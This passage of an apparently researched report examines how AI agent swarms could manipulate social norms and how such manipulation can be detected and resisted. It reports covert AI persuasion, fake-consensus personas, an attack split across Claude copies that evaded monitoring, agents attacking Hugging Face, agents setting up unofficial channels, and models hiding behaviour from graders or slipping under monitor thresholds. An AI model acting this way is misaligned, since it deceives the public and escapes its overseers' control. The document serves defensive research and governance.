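*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) considers agents that, unlike those in that game, plan to change what people say. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled personas that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The personas adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

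Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm of AI agents could tip norms, perhaps starting at the edges of a social network. Their argument rests on the claim that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. A swarm could plant the same message in many separate communities, using personas that appear unconnected but like one another's posts. People would see what looked like independent agreement, give it too much weight and repeat the message themselves, which would add real people to the apparent majority.

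Some of the tools for manipulating norms already exist. Schroeder and colleagues point to deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and to invented news outlets that now influence public debates. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of fictitious posts before the US midterm elections. Inflated view counts make posts look popular, but a high view count indicates attention rather than agreement.

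The evidence that such campaigns change opinions is much weaker. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that operation by hand, which limited its speed and scale, and that AI could remove those limits. They give no case in which a swarm has changed a norm, and call the harms they describe "conditional claims that may materialize". In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) likewise accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

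### When several agents agree

Laboratory experiments have tested whether agreement among AI agents sways people. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had about 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Every participant heard the same arguments, so only the number of agents differed.

When AI agents disagreed with people, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not shift people's views significantly more than one did, perhaps because some people resisted such obvious pressure. One participant compared the five agents to a high school clique. People felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, but did not report learning more from them.

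In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) found signs that people also treat agreement as evidence. Their 127 participants changed their opinions fastest when all three agents opposed them on a factual question. They changed their opinions much less on questions of value. But three opponents also made more arguments than one would, so the effect may not come from their agreement alone. Some participants suspected the agents were coordinating and held to their own view more firmly.

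In both studies, people knew they were talking to AI. A swarm would pose as people, which might make it more persuasive, since agreement among independent people is better evidence than agreement among copies of a model. Neither study tested this, or whether participants went on to influence anyone else.

Field evidence is scarcer. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from either an account labelled as a bot or one that looked human. The awards did not make users more active, and awards that a bot described as lottery prizes made them slightly less active. But a single award is a weak signal, and Oda and colleagues warn that users may be less resistant to bots that simulate human conversation.

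### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A much larger field experiment tested a chatbot that tried to persuade its users without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. They then divided the users at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

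- One group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- Another had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The last group kept the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
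|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, although the effect on the broader attitude scale was just statistically significant.

The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy, it mentioned the policy in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw a mention. But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap between the effects of the covert and open conversations. Among people who did see the chatbot's side of the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

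The covert messages were also weaker. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing matters too, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many users had seen their last covert message days or weeks before the measurement.

Even this restrained effort made users more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company could push harder, but users would then be more likely to notice.

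### Persuasion and apparent majorities

The 1-point result does not refute Schroeder and colleagues, because the covert chatbot gave each user reasons to change their mind about a policy, while a faked majority changes what people believe others think. In Bicchieri's account of social norms, that belief can change behaviour even if a person's own opinion stays the same. The people who played with 18 agents ended up using a description they did not much like. A survey of private opinions, such as the one Velez and colleagues used, could miss this kind of change.

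Each chatbot user talked to the chatbot alone, so a change in one person's opinion gave the others no reason to change theirs. In a group whose members watch one another, each convert makes the new behaviour look more common, which can lead others to adopt it. If a campaign converts 1 per cent of people directly and each convert leads to *r* more converts on average, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) per cent, which is 2 per cent if *r* is 0.5 and 10 per cent if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the change keeps spreading until few people are left to convert. Nobody has measured *r* for a faked consensus, and it could be close to zero for opinions that people rarely discuss.

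The 21-point result also doesn't show that swarms would succeed. It came from a conversation with paid participants about a single topic, and most social media users would scroll past a persona that tried to start one. Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't show this either, because its players earned money by matching their partners, while a voter usually loses nothing by disagreeing with an apparent majority.

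Velez and colleagues' difficulty in reaching people matters for swarms, because a faked majority can't influence anyone who never sees it. Russia's 2016 operation had the same problem, since most of its content reached very few users. But a swarm could post wherever people were already discussing a suitable subject, instead of waiting for a user to raise one, as the chatbot had to.

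## How norm manipulation can be detected and resisted

Some people in those experiments resisted the agents' influence because they suspected the agents of coordinating. A population of only AI agents may have no member that notices such coordination, so the people who build and run the system have to defend it. They can act before deployment, in the system's design, while it is running, or after an attack. Researchers have tested few of these measures against a real attempt to change a norm, so the evidence for most of them comes from experiments on how norms form and break down.

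### Testing before deployment

The most direct test is to build the whole population, start it with the norm it should keep, and add committed agents until the population abandons that norm. With live models, this takes many queries. A group of 24 agents playing for 30 population rounds has 720 meetings and needs 1,440 answers. Testing ten different shares of committed agents, with ten runs per share for each of two conventions, needs 288,000 answers, and that covers only one model, one pair of options and one network. Using stored tables of a model's responses takes far less computation, but it works only when agents choose from a very short list.

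Developers also can't test other companies' agents without access to them. Companies whose agents will interact once deployed would need to test them together, but in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect commercial secrecy to hinder this. They suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests.

Measuring a single model's conformity and bias takes fewer resources than testing a whole population. Suppose that agents have a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.2 towards a good norm. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a bad norm can sustain itself at that majority force unless the bias exceeds 0.27, so it would outlast the attackers who established it. Developers could strengthen the bias or train agents to follow the majority less. At a majority force of 1.5, the threshold drops to 0.14, which the bias of 0.2 exceeds, so the bad norm could no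 longer last. Dissent would rise slightly, with about 3 per cent of agents breaking the good norm at any moment instead of 1 per cent.

Both numbers change with the wording of the prompt, so an attacker who controls what agents read can make the measurement useless. Forecasts from attack-free logs also fail if the population has never come near its tipping point. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

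### Designing the system

Since well-connected agents have the most influence, a designer can reserve those positions for agents that have passed extra checks. This takes time, and an attacker could still take over an agent that has already passed. Limiting every agent to a few fixed partners slows agreement, and for three of the four models tested on networks, it tended to make norms easier to overturn.

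Hammond and colleagues recommend running agents on a variety of models, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. One of their experiments shows that variety can also hinder coordination. They trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to move left, as Indian drivers do. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for ordinary versions. Most mixtures should do better, since the researchers deliberately gave these models opposite habits. Variety also protects less than it appears to if the models learned from much of the same text.

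If anyone can add agents for free, a critical mass of 25 per cent protects a population of 1,000 only until someone adds about 333 more. Verified identities, which link each agent to a responsible person or company, make such an attack harder and let agents build reputations. They also make it easier to track what agents do for their owners, which is why Hammond and colleagues call for monitoring methods that preserve privacy. But a verified identity only shows whose agent is speaking, so it would not have stopped the attack on Microsoft Research's platform in which a trusted agent spread a false accusation.

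Shared memory needs limits on who can write to it, because one altered entry can reach every reader. A designer could let all agents read the rules but only a few change them, keep a log that reveals tampering, and make old entries expire. Agents would then share useful discoveries more slowly, and some might set up unofficial channels, as OpenAI's agents did. An attacker who controlled an agent with write permission would get past these limits. Giving agents a short warning against self-spreading ideas takes almost no effort, though it may not protect against subtler influence.

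### Watching a running population

Suppose the hypothetical refund agents handle 1,000 large refunds a day and normally ask a human about 95 per cent of them. If each decision is independent, chance typically moves the daily rate by about 0.7 percentage points. A sudden fall to 90 per cent would stand out, but a fall of 0.1 points a day would be hard to distinguish from chance, even though it would reach the same level in 50 days. A monitor should therefore compare each day's rate with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous day's rate. Because agents copy one another, the rate varies more than this calculation implies, which leads to more false alarms.

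Monitors that check one agent at a time can miss an attack spread across many. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking jobs, which other copies of Claude then carried out. Anderson recounts that Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch this. He recommends monitors that run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, so that the two are less likely to fail together. He also warns against relying on an extra AI grader during training, because if bad behaviour still earns high rewards, models may learn to hide it from the grader.

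Monitoring works only if it is turned on, and OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems for the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the system could respond automatically. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses, or a return to earlier behaviour, when a population crosses a set threshold. They model this on stock exchange circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. For the most important systems, they also suggest staggering updates so that a faulty model doesn't reach every agent at once. But pauses interrupt useful work, and staggered updates delay security fixes. An attacker could also trigger pauses on purpose, or move the norm slowly enough to stay below the threshold.

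### Repairing a norm after an attack

Removing the attackers is enough to restore the old norm if the population has only one stable state. If it has two, someone has to move the population back to the old norm, for instance by adding agents committed to it. Replacing the ordinary agents a few at a time may not help, because each newcomer learns the manipulated norm from those already there. Replacing many at once is more promising but disrupts more work.

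Clearing every agent's memory avoids that problem, but the population then forms a norm from scratch, which may not be the one it had before the attack. For example, if an attacker had moved 1,000 GPT-4o agents from "White" to "African", clearing their memories would produce "African" again, because groups of that size always chose it when they started with empty memories in Flint and colleagues' simulations.

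A defender would do better to load clean records of the old norm, which requires a copy the attacker couldn't reach. Agents would lose anything useful they had learned since the copy was made. Removing a bias an attacker had planted through training would require retraining or a different model.

### Spreading good behaviour with seed agents

Defenders could add good influence instead of blocking bad influence. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which they called seeds, to persuade others to cooperate, and placed them among unmodified agents.

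Most of the tests used the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five play ten rounds. Each team discusses its choice and then votes for Black (cooperate) or Red (defect).

| | Other team plays Black | Other team plays Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Own team plays Black** | 3, 3 | −6, 6 |
| **Own team plays Red** | 6, −6 | −3, −3 |

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma between the two teams, and three of the rounds count three, five and ten times as much as the others.

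To make a seed, the researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, write arguments for cooperating in five settings, such as climate policy and vaccine sharing. They kept the arguments that appealed to the common good and discarded those that threatened retaliation. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the least cooperative of seven models in an earlier comparison, on the arguments they had kept and tested it in settings it had not seen in training.

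| Seeds in a team of five | Rounds in which the team cooperated | Same, when seeds could state their choice but not argue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | – |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

One seed has only one vote in five, so it must have changed other agents' votes to have such a large effect. Even a team of five agents trained on general reasoning problems instead cooperated only 31 per cent of the time. Hsing and colleagues conclude from the last column that cooperation spreads through argument rather than example.

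That column is hard to interpret, though. Three seeds are a majority, so if they had all voted to cooperate, their team would have cooperated every time, even if they persuaded no one. The reported rate of 50 per cent suggests that the ban on arguing also changed how the seeds voted, or that the figure measures something else, such as the average of both teams.

Some cooperation survived when the researchers replaced the seeds with unmodified agents. In teams that had reached stable, high cooperation, the rate fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent after three seeds were replaced and from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent after a single seed was replaced. Cooperation lasted best in settings where the reasons for it were obvious, such as a pandemic. The remaining agents could still see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have been following that record rather than a norm they had adopted. Having agents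 that had met a seed play a new game together would help to separate these explanations.

Larger teams needed a smaller share of seeds. With one seed in a team of 10 or 15, cooperation reached at least 98 per cent, compared with 40 to 60 per cent without one. In this game, every teammate hears what a seed says, so each argument reaches more agents in a larger team.

Seeds were much less effective when agents met in pairs. In Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents must trade sugar and spice to survive, Hsing and colleagues measured how often trades between two untrained agents succeeded. Late in the run, the rate was 18 per cent with no seeds, 10 per cent when a fifth of the agents were seeds and 55 per cent when half were. In a separate test, a population of only trained agents completed 91.5 per cent of its trades, and an untrained population completed 21.6 per cent. This shows that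 the training carries over to a new game, but not that a few seeds can spread its effects to untrained agents.

Seeds can also leave a population open to exploitation. Their training rewarded cooperation no matter how the other side behaved, and a team that cooperates with a constant defector loses 6 points in an ordinary round instead of 3.

The more basic limit is that an attacker can use the same method. Hsing and colleagues trained a seed to argue for defection, and placing one among Llama 3.1 8B agents cut cooperation from 62 to 13 per cent. For defenders, the most useful next experiment would be to put both kinds of seed in the same team and see which prevails.

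### Who should be able to change a norm

Anything that makes norms harder to overturn protects bad norms as well as good ones. If a longer memory doubled the critical mass from 11 to 22 per cent, an attacker would need 220 committed agents instead of 110 to overturn a norm in a population of 1,000. A developer who discovered that the norm was harmful, and had no other way to change it, would also need 220.

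The developer therefore needs a power that ordinary agents lack, such as the ability to stop the population, rewrite its rules or retrain its model. An attacker who gained that power would not need a critical mass. To limit this danger, an operator could be allowed to pause a population immediately but need a second party's approval to change its norms, much as a stock exchange can halt trading without setting the price at which trading resumes. The second approval would slow urgent repairs, and both parties could still make the same mistake.

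Who can hold such powers depends on who runs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

- **One organisation governs every agent.** It can change the whole system by itself. It may not want to, however, if the norm is profitable, as high prices are for a firm whose agents collude.
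- **Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules.** None can change the whole system alone, and their interests may conflict, so they need to agree in advance on who can order a pause.
- **Agents meet on the open internet.** Nobody has authority over all of them, and any governance comes from many separate bodies.

Most proposals for new institutions concern agents with different owners. Hammond and colleagues call for "normative infrastructure", meaning rules and norms that participants enforce collectively. Identifiers would allow agents to have reputations, which others could use to avoid or punish rule-breakers, and law would settle who pays for harm. They prefer this to letting agents bind themselves irrevocably, because agents could use that ability to make threats as well as promises. They concede that an agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats,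 though it would have to accept the losses from doing so.

Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* proposes public oversight based on model registries, unique identifiers and central incident reporting. It cites maritime law as an example of countries cooperating to govern a shared space. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, a September 2026 announcement from a research funder, adds automated containment, and insurance and purchasing rules that reward responsible behaviour.

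These plans face several obstacles. An agent, its owner and the computer it runs on may be in different countries, and Hammond and colleagues note that international oversight of AI has been slow to develop. People who run open models on their own machines may ignore a registry. Companies have a commercial reason to build tools that help agents communicate, but less reason to build tools that report what went wrong, so governments may have to pay for those.

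Liability may also fail in the cases that matter most here. The law often holds someone responsible only if they failed to take reasonable care. If a harmful norm emerges among agents from 50 firms and none of them could have foreseen it, a court might find nobody liable. Where several firms are at fault, a court can sometimes make any one of them pay for all the harm. That would help the victims, but it might discourage careful firms from letting their agents deal with other firms' agents.

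A public authority could also become a manipulator, because the power to switch off agents that follow a harmful norm would let it switch off agents that follow a norm it merely dislikes. Published rules, a right of appeal and a record of every intervention would make abuse easier to see, but they would slow interventions. Agents would also have to accept the authority's orders, and the theory of the multi-agent off-switch suggests that a group may fail to accept them even when each member would accept correction on its own.

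### Practice in 2026

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the safety tests it has undergone. As of late August 2026, Anderson had found only two kinds of multi-agent test in them. One was Vending-Bench Arena, the contest between vending-machine businesses. The other, in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, was a set of basic tests of what groups of agents can do. Neither measures how many committed agents it takes to overturn a norm or whether a changed norm lasts. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) also acknowledges that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation.

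In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues recommended studying how well simulations match real deployments and documenting which AI systems depend on the same models and tools, besides testing groups of agents. Such a record would show which populations a single faulty update could affect.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence backed by more than 30 countries, covers similar risks, including the chance that agents built on the same model will fail together. It lists monitoring of agents' interactions among the measures researchers have proposed, and describes automatic ways of collecting the necessary data as still under study. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the report does not recommend particular policies. The report describes real-world evidence of multi-agent failures as limited. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face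 five months after it was published, which adds to the evidence, although that attack began in a test and not in ordinary use.

Official advice has started to cover groups of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing agent risks, but classes work on multi-agent systems as ongoing research. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *When AI agents interact* advises organisations to test their agents together, and to agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation with other organisations before their agents interact. It also advises assuming that an agent dealing with anonymous parties may be attacked, and limiting what that agent can access.

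In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org, announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. It covers realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor and control agent populations in use. Single grants can reach $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The fund could pay for research on whether an automatic pause stops a harmful norm from spreading, but not for a campaign to make such pauses compulsory, because its terms exclude work aimed at advocating particular laws or policies.
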